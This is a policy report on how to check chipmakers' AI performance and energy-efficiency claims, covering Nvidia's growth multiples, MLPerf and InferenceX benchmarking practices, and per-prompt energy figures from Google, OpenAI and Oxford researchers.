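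| Year of claim | Claimed gain | Period | What Nvidia compared | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25-fold | 5 years | molecular simulations | 90% |
| 2020 | 317-fold | 7.5 years | one class of AI calculations | 116% |
| 2023 | 1,000-fold | 10 years | one GPU running AI models | 100% |
| 2024 | 1,000-fold | 8 years | peak performance, FP16 to sparse FP4 | 139% |
| 2025 | 4,000-fold | 6 years | a 72-GPU system and an older machine | 298% |
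| 2026 | 5,000-fold | 12 years | peak performance, FP32 to sparse FP4 | 103% |

Nvidia had changed the unit from a chip to a machine, which can also become faster by containing more chips, so the jump to 298% does not mean that progress sped up in 2025. Officials should ask what unit a new multiple refers to before comparing it with the last one.

### The MIT study

Two chips make a poor trend, whichever two they are. Del Sozzo and colleagues, a group at MIT that includes Flamm, collected data on 102 Nvidia GPUs for data centres, released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each property:

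speed = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, and the yearly growth rate is e^β − 1. Every chip affects the result, so a single flattering start or end point matters much less.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that dense FP16 performance grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Counting sparsity raises the rate to 73%, which is 65 percentage points below Huang's law. When they took only the fastest chip of each year, the dense rate was 69%, close to the 71% implied by Dally's 5,000-fold claim after correction.

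Memory improved far more slowly. The amount of memory attached to a chip doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, as did bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the memory and the chip. At these rates, arithmetic performance grows 48-fold in eight years, while bandwidth grows about fivefold. This affects chatbots because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each token. Dally says this stage depends heavily on bandwidth. Peak performance may therefore be the wrong measure, even after every correction, for a government that wants to know how many users a data centre can serve.

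The MIT rates also include some changes in precision. Nvidia's chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the researchers used FP32 speeds for the earlier ones. That is reasonable, since those chips had to do 16-bit work on 32-bit circuits, but it means the 62% rate includes one switch to shorter numbers. The 51% rate for FP32 also counts TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, though Epoch AI lists it as a 19-bit format.

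### Why Epoch AI found a lower rate

Epoch AI also tracks 16-bit speed and reports growth of only 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Both groups took their speed figures largely from the manufacturers, so their estimates differ because of how they chose and grouped the chips.

Epoch AI's dataset includes gaming cards, Google's in-house chips and products from small Chinese firms. A simple trend line gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as one that fills entire data centres. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs because Nvidia has more than 90% of that market.

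The treatment of tensor cores makes an even bigger difference for some chips. Epoch AI puts 16-bit arithmetic on ordinary circuits in one series and 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores in another, and describes the tensor cores as an additional improvement. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does about 130 TFLOPS on its ordinary circuits and 990 on its tensor cores. Compared with the faster P100, the first figure gives growth of 33% a year and the second 82%, for the same two chips. (The separation is also incomplete, since the B200 appears in both series with 2,200 TFLOPS.)

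Epoch AI's 2023 study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, fitted no trend for 16-bit tensor arithmetic because it had data on only eight chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a single series because the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the chip, and Nvidia can shrink one to make room for the other. A single series seems the better choice for AI, since AI programs run most of their calculations on the tensor cores.

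Epoch AI's own data support the higher rate when limited to the chips that leading developers use. BOND's investor report *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's finding that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, or 60% a year, which is almost the MIT figure. A forecast of what the largest AI developers will have should therefore use about 60%. The 36% rate describes the average new product on the market, regardless of sales.

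A finance ministry may care more about performance per dollar. Epoch AI weighted each chip by the amount spent on it and found that this measure grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A company or a critic could therefore choose the period that best supports their case.

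### Is a gain from lower precision a real gain?

Nvidia can reply that customers don't buy 16-bit arithmetic for its own sake. If a model answers equally well at 4 bits, its users get more answers per second, and comparing chips at 16 bits leaves out that improvement.

The engineering behind this argument is good. A chip can represent only 16 values with 4 bits, so Nvidia's format, NVFP4, has to place them carefully. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number. The developer can also clip the rare extreme values. In Dally's example, a model's weights range from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Clipping the few large weights to the narrower range introduces some error but puts all 16 values where most of the weights are. Dally says clipping makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

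The gain is real for people who run models that tolerate the format. But a 6-bit format is not equivalent to a 16-bit one, and Dally compares rounding errors, not the quality of a model's answers. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that converting a model to fewer bits takes extra computation and that the methods usually suit only particular data and fields. A buyer should ask for the model's test results at the precision used for the advertised speed.

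Physics simulations often need FP64 arithmetic, which Nvidia has been cutting back on to make room for AI. The FP64 speed of its fastest chips peaked in 2022 with the H100 and has fallen since. By 2025, AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at FP64. A national laboratory that chose its next supercomputer by Huang's law could end up with a slower machine for its own work.

The bigger problem is that the gain from shorter number formats will run out. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more remain before a number has a single bit. If each doubled the speed, the fourfold gain would equal about 19 months of growth at 138% a year. Dally is more hopeful and expects formats well below 4 bits. He notes that clever coding can store a symbol in less than one bit on average, but concedes that the next step will be harder than the earlier ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues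 doubt that even the lower growth rates they report will last, because many of the gains came from changes such as shorter formats and joined dies, which may soon yield less.

### The Rubin generation

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is easier to compare with Blackwell in one respect, because Nvidia no longer mentions sparse speeds for it, according to SemiAnalysis, which says few developers had adopted sparsity because their models lost accuracy. But anyone who compares Rubin's dense speed with Blackwell's sparse speed would underestimate the improvement by half. SemiAnalysis's pre-launch specifications gave Rubin's main chip 33,300 TFLOPS at dense FP4, which is 3.3 times Blackwell's dense speed but only 1.7 times the sparse figure of 20,000 in Huang's 2024 speech.

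The 3.3-fold gain is a like-for-like comparison, since both chips have two dies and both speeds are for dense FP4. But the number of transistors rose by only 60%, so most of the gain must come from how Nvidia uses them. After Blackwell Ultra, officials should check the 16-bit speed before assuming all arithmetic has sped up equally.

Product names also need checking. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack "NVL144", counting dies, although the rack holds 72 GPU packages, as many as the Blackwell rack called "NVL72". Nvidia had gone back to counting packages by July 2026, when *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported early test results.

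### The limits of data sheets

All of these growth rates, including the independent ones, are based on the manufacturers' stated speeds. Nvidia calculates them for the boost clock, a rate that a chip can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's public documents on Blackwell were less complete than those on earlier chips, so they had to infer some values. They found no usable launch price for about a third of the 102 GPUs.

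Peak performance can understate progress as well as overstate it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' 8-bit peak performance grew 2.6-fold.

Analysts can use data sheets to catch a change in numerical precision, a flattering start year or a rack with a misleading name. But to find out whether a chip ever reaches its stated speed, someone has to run a program on it and time it.

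## Measuring the speed a chip delivers

Chips rarely come close to their peak performance on real work. A large training run reaches roughly 40% of peak, and chips that answer users' questions can stay below 5%. Chipmakers publish many of their measured speeds through MLPerf, an industry test with common rules and a review by competitors. An MLPerf result is much better evidence than a data sheet, but the companies run the tests themselves and choose which ones to enter.

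### Why programs run below peak

When a chip runs below its peak speed, the main reason is usually memory. The invented K1 chip, for example, has a peak of 1,000 TFLOPS at FP16 and memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes per second. It runs a language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 200 billion bytes. To write one token, the K1 has to read every weight, which takes 50 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes 0.2 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets 20 tokens per second, and the chip runs at 0.4% of its peak.

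Operators get around this by serving many users at once, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to every user's text. With 100 users, the K1 does 20 milliseconds of arithmetic in every 50 and reaches 40% of peak. In practice, the chip also has to read each user's conversation from memory, so every extra user slows the others down. A company that promises fast replies has to serve fewer people per chip, and Nvidia acknowledges that this leaves computing capacity underused.

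Large models also run on many chips at once, and the chips spend time waiting for each other's results. In MLPerf's April 2026 round, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced 9,821 tokens per second per chip. Four such racks joined produced 8,661 per chip, or 12% less. When the systems also had to answer within a time limit, the loss was 33%. The entries may also have differed in tuning, so the network between racks might not explain the whole loss.

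Heat slows chips less in a well-cooled hall. When training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta found that speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the chips lowered their clock rates in the midday warmth. Software affects speed far more, as the April results show.

### Working out the fraction of peak

For a language model, an official can estimate the fraction of peak from three numbers:

fraction of peak = tokens per second per chip × 2 × weights used per token / peak performance

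DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them per token, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. In the April round, Nvidia's GB300 system generated 8,064 tokens per second per chip under a time limit, which comes to 597 TFLOPS. The chip's dense FP4 peak in that system is 15,000 TFLOPS (14,000 in the version for smaller servers), so it achieved 4.0% of its peak. The true share is somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out the work of processing the prompt and relating each token to the earlier text.

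The peak in the formula has to be the peak for the precision the program used. Dividing the same 597 TFLOPS by the chip's 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOPS would give 24%.

Training gets closer to a chip's peak speed than serving users does, because it processes large blocks of text at once and no user is waiting. Meta reported about 400 TFLOPS per chip when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100s, which have a peak of 989. That is about 40% of the peak, and this percentage is the utilisation in the European Commission's formula for training compute. If a developer reports 15% for a large training run, the figure may be true, but a regulator should ask to see the logs.

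### How an MLPerf result comes about

MLPerf belongs to MLCommons, an association with more than 125 member organisations, many of which make or sell the hardware being tested. Working groups of members choose the tests, and task forces build them. For the April round, MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) lists engineers from Nvidia and Krai as leaders of the text-to-video test, and engineers from Dell and AMD as leaders of another. Nvidia also thanks its engineer, among other staff, for its own results. This overlap is hard to avoid because the people who know how to test AI chips mostly work for companies that sell them. MLPerf's submission rules, as of 2024, therefore have an advisory board review each proposed test, and working groups generally try to get opinions from outside the submitting companies.

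Each submitter then runs the tests on its own machines. A standard program called the load generator sends the requests and records the times. In the offline scenario, all the requests are available at the start. In the server scenario, they arrive one by one and the system has to answer within a time limit. The answers must also reach a minimum accuracy, so a company cannot gain speed by making the model's output much worse.

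MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* explains that every submitter in the closed division has to use the same model. In the open division, submitters may change the model or retrain it, so open results are weak evidence of which chip is faster. Even in the closed division, companies may write their own software and store the model's numbers in fewer bits, so a closed result reflects both the chip and the skill of the engineers who tuned it.

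After the deadline, the submitters can see all of each other's results and code. Each must review at least one competitor's entry, and they have a week to file objections. If they cannot agree on an objection, they vote, and a company may vote on its own entry. MLPerf describes this as a "balance of interests" rather than a ban on conflicts of interest. If a vote is tied, a committee member who submitted nothing decides. If no such member is willing, the tie is broken with a random number generator.

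Rivals make good inspectors because they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. But they can also share an interest in loose rules. Outsiders can't tell how strict the rivals were, because the committee keeps its deliberations and votes confidential, and MLPerf later deletes the private files in which the companies argued.

Some entries also go through an audit. Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, describes how the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, logs in to the company's machine and spends between four hours and several days re-running tests of the auditor's choice. The new results should be within about 2% of the submitted ones. To catch a system that has stored the answers, the auditor can ask the company to damage the model slightly. An honest system will then give bad answers at about the same speed. (Jiang was also an author of Nvidia's November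 2026 post about its newest MLPerf results.)

MLCommons also sets rules for how companies advertise MLPerf results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that runs an MLPerf test without submitting the result for review to call the result "unverified". A company that breaks the guidelines must take the material down within three business days, and MLCommons can bar it from future rounds.

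### What submitters may withhold

A company can skip any test it expects to lose. It can also withdraw some or all of its results nearly three weeks after the deadline, when it has seen everyone else's. Even if every number in the published table is accurate, the table is selective, because it contains only results that each company was content to show next to its competitors'.

How much code a company must disclose depends on whether customers can buy the system. If the system is on sale, other people must be able to obtain all the software needed to repeat the result. For a "preview" system, which will go on sale soon, or a research system, the company can keep programs private and give only a checksum, a code that identifies a file without revealing its contents. The company must later match or beat a preview result with a product on sale, or MLPerf marks the preview result invalid. Companies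 don't have to do this for research systems, so an official should check the category before relying on a result.

### The April 2026 round

Nvidia's main news in April was that its GB300 system had become up to 2.7 times as fast in six months without any change to the hardware. The figures are in tokens per second per chip, which Nvidia calculated by dividing each system's total by its number of chips:

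| Test | September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21-fold |

Nebius, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, achieved the largest gain. Engineers merged small operations into larger ones, so that the chips spent less time on overhead, and spread the requests more evenly. Some of the gain reflected a low starting point. In September the server result was only half the offline result, which suggests that Nvidia had not yet tuned the software for answering under a time limit. By April it was 82% of the offline result. The gain on Llama 3.1 405B, an older and more familiar model, was much smaller.

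The improvement was real, and HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported further software gains of up to 1.6-fold by September 2026. A measured speed therefore goes out of date quickly. An official who had judged the GB300 by its DeepSeek-R1 server result in September 2025 would have underestimated its speed seven months later by almost two-thirds. Peak performance does not have this problem, which is one argument for using it in rules that have to last for years.

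The April MLPerf round did not show which company made the best chip, because the companies entered different tests and different kinds of hardware. Nvidia entered every new test and submitted systems of up to 288 chips. AMD did not enter the DeepSeek-R1 test, where Nvidia was strongest, and Intel submitted workstation chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) called AMD's comparisons of eight-chip servers the most transparent head-to-head data available. On the older Llama 2 70B model, AMD's MI355X reached 97% of the speed of Nvidia's B200 in the server scenario and 119% in the interactive scenario, which has tighter time limits. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whether AMD came out ahead depended on which Nvidia chip it was compared with. The MI355X beat the B200 by 15% in the server scenario but reached only 82% of the speed of the newer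 B300.

The round did provide some evidence that the numbers are repeatable. Nine of AMD's partners submitted results on AMD hardware, and all the results were within 4% of AMD's own. The partners sell that hardware, so they are not independent, but they would have had trouble matching an invented figure.

Google did not enter its current chip, Ironwood. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that AMD said it would submit DeepSeek results. AMD did so in September and came first, with a cluster of 512 chips against Nvidia's 288. Total speed is of little use for comparing chips unless the systems are the same size.

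### Launch claims and later measurements

When Nvidia announced the GB200 in March 2024, it said the chip would run language models up to 30 times as fast as the same number of H100s. The figure was a projection for one very large model. In the April 2025 round of MLPerf, Nvidia again reported a 30-fold lead, this time over the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. But it was comparing a rack of 72 chips with a server of 8, so per chip the GB200 was a little over three times as fast.

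That result does not refute the launch claim, because the model and the time limits were different. How much faster a new chip looks depends heavily on how quickly each user has to get an answer. Nvidia's Rubin generation shows how far the ratio can move. On paper, Rubin has a little over twice the peak FP4 performance of the chip in the GB300. In the September 2026 round of MLPerf, HardverFokusz.hu reported, it was 95% faster than the GB300. In November, Nvidia (2026) announced an advantage of more than tenfold per kilowatt, based on a test in which every user had to get at least 50 tokens per second:

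| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests served at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 46 | 1,294 |

The gain per chip is 28-fold. The gain per kilowatt is smaller because Nvidia assigns 2.5 times as much power to each Rubin chip in its figures. At 50 tokens per second, the GB300 could handle only one request per chip, like the K1 with a single user, while Rubin could still handle 32. A government that plans a fast service for programmers might see a gain of this size, but one that processes documents overnight should expect a gain closer to twofold.

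The November figures come from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test for AI services. MLCommons (2026) created it partly because test rounds every six months had become too slow for buyers. Submitters measure a system at several levels of demand, and MLCommons plots the results as steps, so that nobody gets credit for a speed between two measured points. This prevents invented values but can exaggerate the gap between two chips. The GB300 was giving its users 56.2 tokens per second, more than the required 50, so it could perhaps have served a few more users. A company launching a new chip has little reason to measure extra points for its old one.

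Companies can also submit to Endpoints at any time, and when Nvidia published its comparison, MLCommons had verified the GB300 results but the Rubin results were still provisional. Under the rules for the older rounds, submitters had to wait until the review was over before publishing their results. An official who receives an Endpoints figure should ask whether it has passed review since the announcement.

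### InferenceX, a test that outsiders run

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs a competing test called InferenceX. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes continuous tests across hundreds of chips with widely used open-source software. By August 2026 the firm was using more than 1,000 chips. It publishes the settings, logs and results so that others can repeat its measurements.

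InferenceX differs from MLPerf mainly in that SemiAnalysis decides what to run, so a chipmaker cannot leave out a model on which its product does badly, or withdraw a result after seeing a rival's. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* also says that entrants in other benchmarks often submit software built for the benchmark, which customers would not use. If so, MLPerf shows what a chip can do when its maker's best engineers work on it, while InferenceX comes closer to what an ordinary customer gets, which matters more to a ministry buying chips.

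SemiAnalysis calls InferenceX independent and vendor neutral, and it counts as an independent measurement by the definition used here. But the firm depends on the industry for equipment. In the project's README, SemiAnalysis thanks Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Ian Buck for access to a GB200 rack and B200 chips, and Nvidia engineers for their contributions. It also acknowledges computing time from cloud companies including CoreWeave, Oracle, Nebius and TensorWave. Nebius is the company behind Nvidia's 2.7-fold gain in MLPerf, and TensorWave rents out AMD chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters* lists Google, which designs its own AI chips, along with large buyers such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

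SemiAnalysis earns its money from subscriptions, data models for institutions and advisory work, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*. This does not show that its results are biased, and the published settings make crude favouritism risky. Uneven help from chipmakers is a more likely problem. A chipmaker that lends its newest machines and sends engineers to tune them will probably look better than one that does not, even if SemiAnalysis treats both fairly.

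### How an industry body policed Intel's results

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an older industry body, showed in February 2024 that such organisations do act against their own members. Its SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark times a set of ordinary programs on server processors. Intel's compiler, which translates program code into instructions for the chip, contained an optimisation for one of these programs. SPEC ruled that the compiler used advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data, and that the optimisation had "narrow applicability", as quoted in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*. SPEC attached a notice to more than 2,600 results, according to Tom's Hardware.

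The results were accurate, since the processors did run the program that fast. But the conditions were favourable, because a customer's own programs would not have sped up. The effect on the overall score was also smaller than on the one program. SPEC's integer score is the tenth root of the product of ten programs' ratios, so doubling the speed of one program raises the score by only 7%.

SPEC's ruling is reassuring about the honesty of its process, but it came after server makers such as Dell had published thousands of results, and buyers had presumably used some of them. SPEC left the old results online with a notice attached, so an official who had copied a score into a spreadsheet in 2023 would not have seen the notice. MLCommons keeps a log of results that it has changed or invalidated after publication. Checking it takes a few minutes and is worth doing before any large purchase.

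### Governments as buyers

A government that buys computers can write its own test into the contract. The US Department of Energy does this for its supercomputers, which it orders years before the chips exist. Its laboratories send bidders a set of programs that resemble the laboratories' work, and each bidder states how fast its machine will run them. When the machine arrives, the laboratory checks that everything functions, times the agreed programs, and runs a mix of jobs for an extended period to see how often the machine fails. The supplier has to fix any shortfall before the laboratory accepts the machine.

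Peak performance indicates little about how fast the laboratories' programs will run, so they do not rely on it. El Capitan, the machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that led the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2025, had a peak of 2,746 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 TFLOPS) in 64-bit arithmetic. On Linpack, which solves a huge set of equations whose coefficients are nearly all nonzero, it reached 1,742 petaflops, or 63% of peak. On HPCG, which solves equations whose coefficients are mostly zero, as many physical simulations do, it reached 17.4 petaflops, or 0.6% of peak and a hundredth of the Linpack result.

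All three figures are accurate, and El Capitan was the fastest machine in the world on both tests. HPCG does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so it mostly measures memory and network speed. A weather service whose programs behave like HPCG would gain little from a machine with twice the peak performance and the same memory bandwidth.

Smaller buyers can also use this approach. A ministry that rents AI computing can specify in its contract the model, the precision, the minimum speed per user and the number of users the service must support at once. It can then check these with the MLPerf Endpoints software, which needs only the service's web address. The measurement includes the supplier's software and network, which the ministry is also paying for. If the ministry publishes the result without submitting it to MLCommons for review, it has to label the result "unverified", as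 a chipmaker would.

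## Checking energy-efficiency claims

AI companies publish figures for the energy a chip uses per operation and a chatbot uses per answer, and both have fallen quickly. These figures are mostly believable, but a grid planner needs to know the total electricity that data centres draw, which is rising. Planners can learn almost nothing about that total from the efficiency figures, so they should start from electricity meter readings.

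### How consumption can rise while efficiency improves

A simple formula links the three quantities:

total energy = energy per operation × operations per answer × number of answers

Multiplying the first two factors gives the energy per answer. Suppose a chatbot company replaces its old chips with the K1, the hypothetical chip from earlier sections, which needs half as much energy per operation. The company's new model writes longer answers, which take 1.5 times as many operations, and the better service attracts four times as many questions.

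| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 2 picojoules | 1 picojoule |
| Energy per answer | 0.48 watt-hours (Wh) | 0.36 Wh |
| Answers per day | 500 million | 2 billion |
| Energy per day | 240 megawatt-hours | 720 megawatt-hours |
| Average power | 10 megawatts (MW) | 30 MW |

The company can truthfully announce that it has halved its energy per operation and cut its energy per answer by a quarter, even though it now needs three times as much power. Forecasters also expect data centres' actual total power use to keep growing. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres could use about 11.8% of US power by the end of the decade.

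### Google's figure for Gemini

Google has published an unusually detailed account of the energy its Gemini assistant uses. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) put the median text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 Wh, about what a television uses in nine seconds. They recorded the power drawn by Google's servers in normal operation, added it up over a day or longer and divided the total by the number of prompts.

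The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of the 0.24 Wh total. The processors and memory of their host computers used 0.06 Wh, idle machines held in reserve 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh. Many outside tests count only the chips and run them at full load. When Google did the same, using only its most efficient data centres, it got 0.10 Wh, but it chose to publish the higher figure.

The 0.24 Wh figure excludes the energy used by model training, data storage, networks outside Google and users' devices. Training is probably the largest of these, since Google earlier reported that running models used only about three fifths of its machine-learning energy.

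For a planner, the bigger problem is how Google calculates the median. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models instead of metering individual prompts. It then ranks the models by that average and publishes the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

Google published the median energy used per prompt but not the mean, which must be multiplied by the number of prompts to get total energy. Suppose a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each, a larger one answers 30% at 1 Wh, and a reasoning model answers 10% at 10 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 1.44 Wh, six times as high. If the reasoning model used 100 Wh per prompt, the median would stay the same. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few high-energy prompts distort the mean. The median is a sensible choice for describing a typical prompt, but it can't be used to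 calculate total energy.

The paper's other headline figure, a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt within a year, also describes the median prompt. It implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, more than twice the 3 Wh that an outside researcher had estimated for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to better use of the machines.

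Some of the fall may have come from moving prompts to smaller models, which can shift the median abruptly. If the small model in the example had answered only 49% of prompts and the larger one 41%, the median would have been 1 Wh. Moving 11% of all prompts from the larger model to the small one would then cut the median by three quarters but the mean by only 5%. Google does not publish the share of prompts each model answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from this.

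Google also reported a 44-fold fall in carbon emissions per prompt. That figure includes Google's purchases of clean energy, which do not reduce the load on the grid. Google acknowledges in the same paper that its electricity consumption continued to grow from 2023 to 2024.

### OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT

OpenAI disclosed its energy use in a single sentence of a June 2025 blog post, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Elsworth and colleagues object that Altman explained neither the method nor what the figure includes. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed "a real number" but also found much of the detail missing.

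The two figures therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT uses more energy than Gemini. If Altman's "average" is a mean, it is raised by long answers that barely affect Google's median, and ChatGPT may be more efficient. If Altman's figure leaves out cooling and idle machines, Gemini may be more efficient.

Epoch AI had estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt, based on an assumed size for GPT-4o and the use of Nvidia's H100 chips. That makes Altman's number plausible, but other methods give very different results. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) found estimates from 0.24 to 3 Wh per query.

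A billion queries a day at 0.34 Wh each would need an average of 14 MW. A single hall of 100,000 AI chips can draw about seven times as much. A forecast based on these chat figures would leave out training, long reasoning tasks and everything else data centres do.

### Measurements on open models

Outsiders cannot directly measure the energy that Gemini or ChatGPT uses, but they can measure open-weight models running on their own hardware. Chung and colleagues' *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) is a public tool for this, with a leaderboard of results. It measures the energy used by Nvidia chips such as the H100 while they handle many requests together, as a commercial service would. A rival project, the AI Energy Score, sends one request at a time.

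Such choices can change the result several-fold. Elsworth and colleagues compared two sets of measurements for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model, and found about 0.28 Wh per prompt in one and 1.7 Wh in the other.

The broadest recent measurements come from the University of Oxford. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the energy use of 86 models on seven tests while keeping the hardware busy. The table shows some of their results beside the chip-only part of Google's figure.

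| What was measured | Model and hardware | Longest answer allowed | Chip energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt, May 2025 | Gemini, Google's data centres | not published | 0.14 Wh |
| Correct answer, following instructions | median of all setups, from one gaming card to eight H100s | 8,000 tokens | 0.12 Wh |
| Correct answer, programming | median of the same setups | 32,000 tokens | 5.9 Wh |
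| Correct answer, competition mathematics | gpt-oss-120b, one RTX PRO 6000 | 32,000 tokens | 1.5 Wh |
| Correct answer, competition mathematics | GLM-4.7 with reasoning, eight H100s | 32,000 tokens | 50 Wh |

The two mathematics rows show the setups that used the least and the most energy among those that solved at least 80% of the problems. All the Oxford figures include the energy spent on wrong answers, so the energy used per attempt is lower than the figures shown.

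Google's figure looks realistic for short answers, since the simplest task in the Oxford study used about the same energy. But a correct programming answer used roughly 40 times as much as Google's median prompt, and the most energy-intensive mathematics answer used about 350 times as much.

Reasoning accounts for part of the difference. Yang and Armour tested 44 setups with reasoning on and off. Turning it on multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points, although eight setups scored lower. Each token also took more energy as answers grew longer, reaching 2 to 4.9 times the starting amount by the end of very long outputs, because the chips could handle fewer requests at once.

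Agents probably use even more energy, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task and process a growing record of its work at each call. The Oxford tests included tool use but no long agent runs. The 2025 disclosures are therefore still reasonable for a short chat answer, but they are out of date as a guide to the energy consumed by AI use as a whole. The size of the error depends on the share of long tasks, which only the companies know.

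The Oxford results also give little reason to expect every company to match Google's 33-fold improvement. On fixed hardware, energy per point of score showed no clear trend with a model's release date. The best setups were 5 to 32 times as efficient as the oldest ones, so a company that compares only its best models can show rapid progress while the typical model barely improves. (The study included few models from before mid-2025, so it could have missed a slower trend.)

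### Rated power and measured draw

The rated power on a chip's data sheet is a limit, and the power the chip draws depends on its workload. An H100's limit is 700 watts, so the chips in a server with eight have a combined limit of 5,600 watts. When Yang and Armour sent such a server one request at a time, the chips drew between 1,700 and 3,200 watts, or 30 to 57% of the limit. With many requests at once, they drew about 1.5 times as much power but produced 11 times as many tokens, so each token took less energy. A low power draw can therefore mean that a chip is wasting energy.

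Outsiders who study commercial services often have only the rated power to work with. Gao, Wang and Yu's *Token Arena* (2026) estimates energy per token by multiplying the rated power by an assumed utilisation and by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), then dividing by the service's measured speed. PUE is the site's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. When in doubt, the researchers choose the assumption that gives the higher estimate, so their results are better used as upper limits than as measurements.

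Rated power can also understate what a site needs, because it covers only the chip. Google's total was about 1.7 times the energy of its AI chips alone. If a K1 rated at 1,000 watts draws 600 watts on average and the site needs 1.7 times that, the total is 1,020 watts per chip. A planner who used the data sheet would be almost right, but only because it overstates the chip's average draw by about as much as it leaves out for the rest of the site.

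An energy comparison can reverse depending on which components the tester counts. Nvidia's small GB10 computer used 39% less energy than its RTX PRO 6000 card when Yang and Armour counted only the GB10's graphics processor, but 3% more when they also counted the rest of the GB10's chip package, including memory. The card's reading included its memory in both comparisons.

### What governments collect

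The EU already requires data centres to report their energy use. According to the industry association EUDCA, the rule applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power, and operators must report by 15 May each year. IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* says that about 770 sites, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round. The 87% in the title covers only the sites that reported, which may be greener than the rest.

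Even the returns that arrive can have gaps. In the Netherlands, 104 sites reported in 2025, while outside counts of all Dutch data centres ranged from 184 to 289, though some of these may be too small to have to report. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) found that 27% of the 104 gave no figures for total and computing energy. Those sites had 48% of the reported floor space, so on average they were two and a half times as large as the others. If they use as much energy per square metre as the others, the true total for the 104 sites is nearly double the reported total.

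Ireland had trouble collecting the data at all, as the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes.

The public sees much less data than the EU collects. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists requested the full returns in all 27 member states and a sample from the European Commission, and said they met a "wall of silence". In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme for individual data centres, with the first labels due in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

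In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), Lighthouse Reports objects that the labels show efficiency ratios instead of each site's actual consumption. Lighthouse is a party to the dispute, but the objection is sound for grid planning, because a 5 MW site and a 500 MW site can have the same ratio. Officials may have better access to the returns than journalists, since some countries collect them through a national platform.

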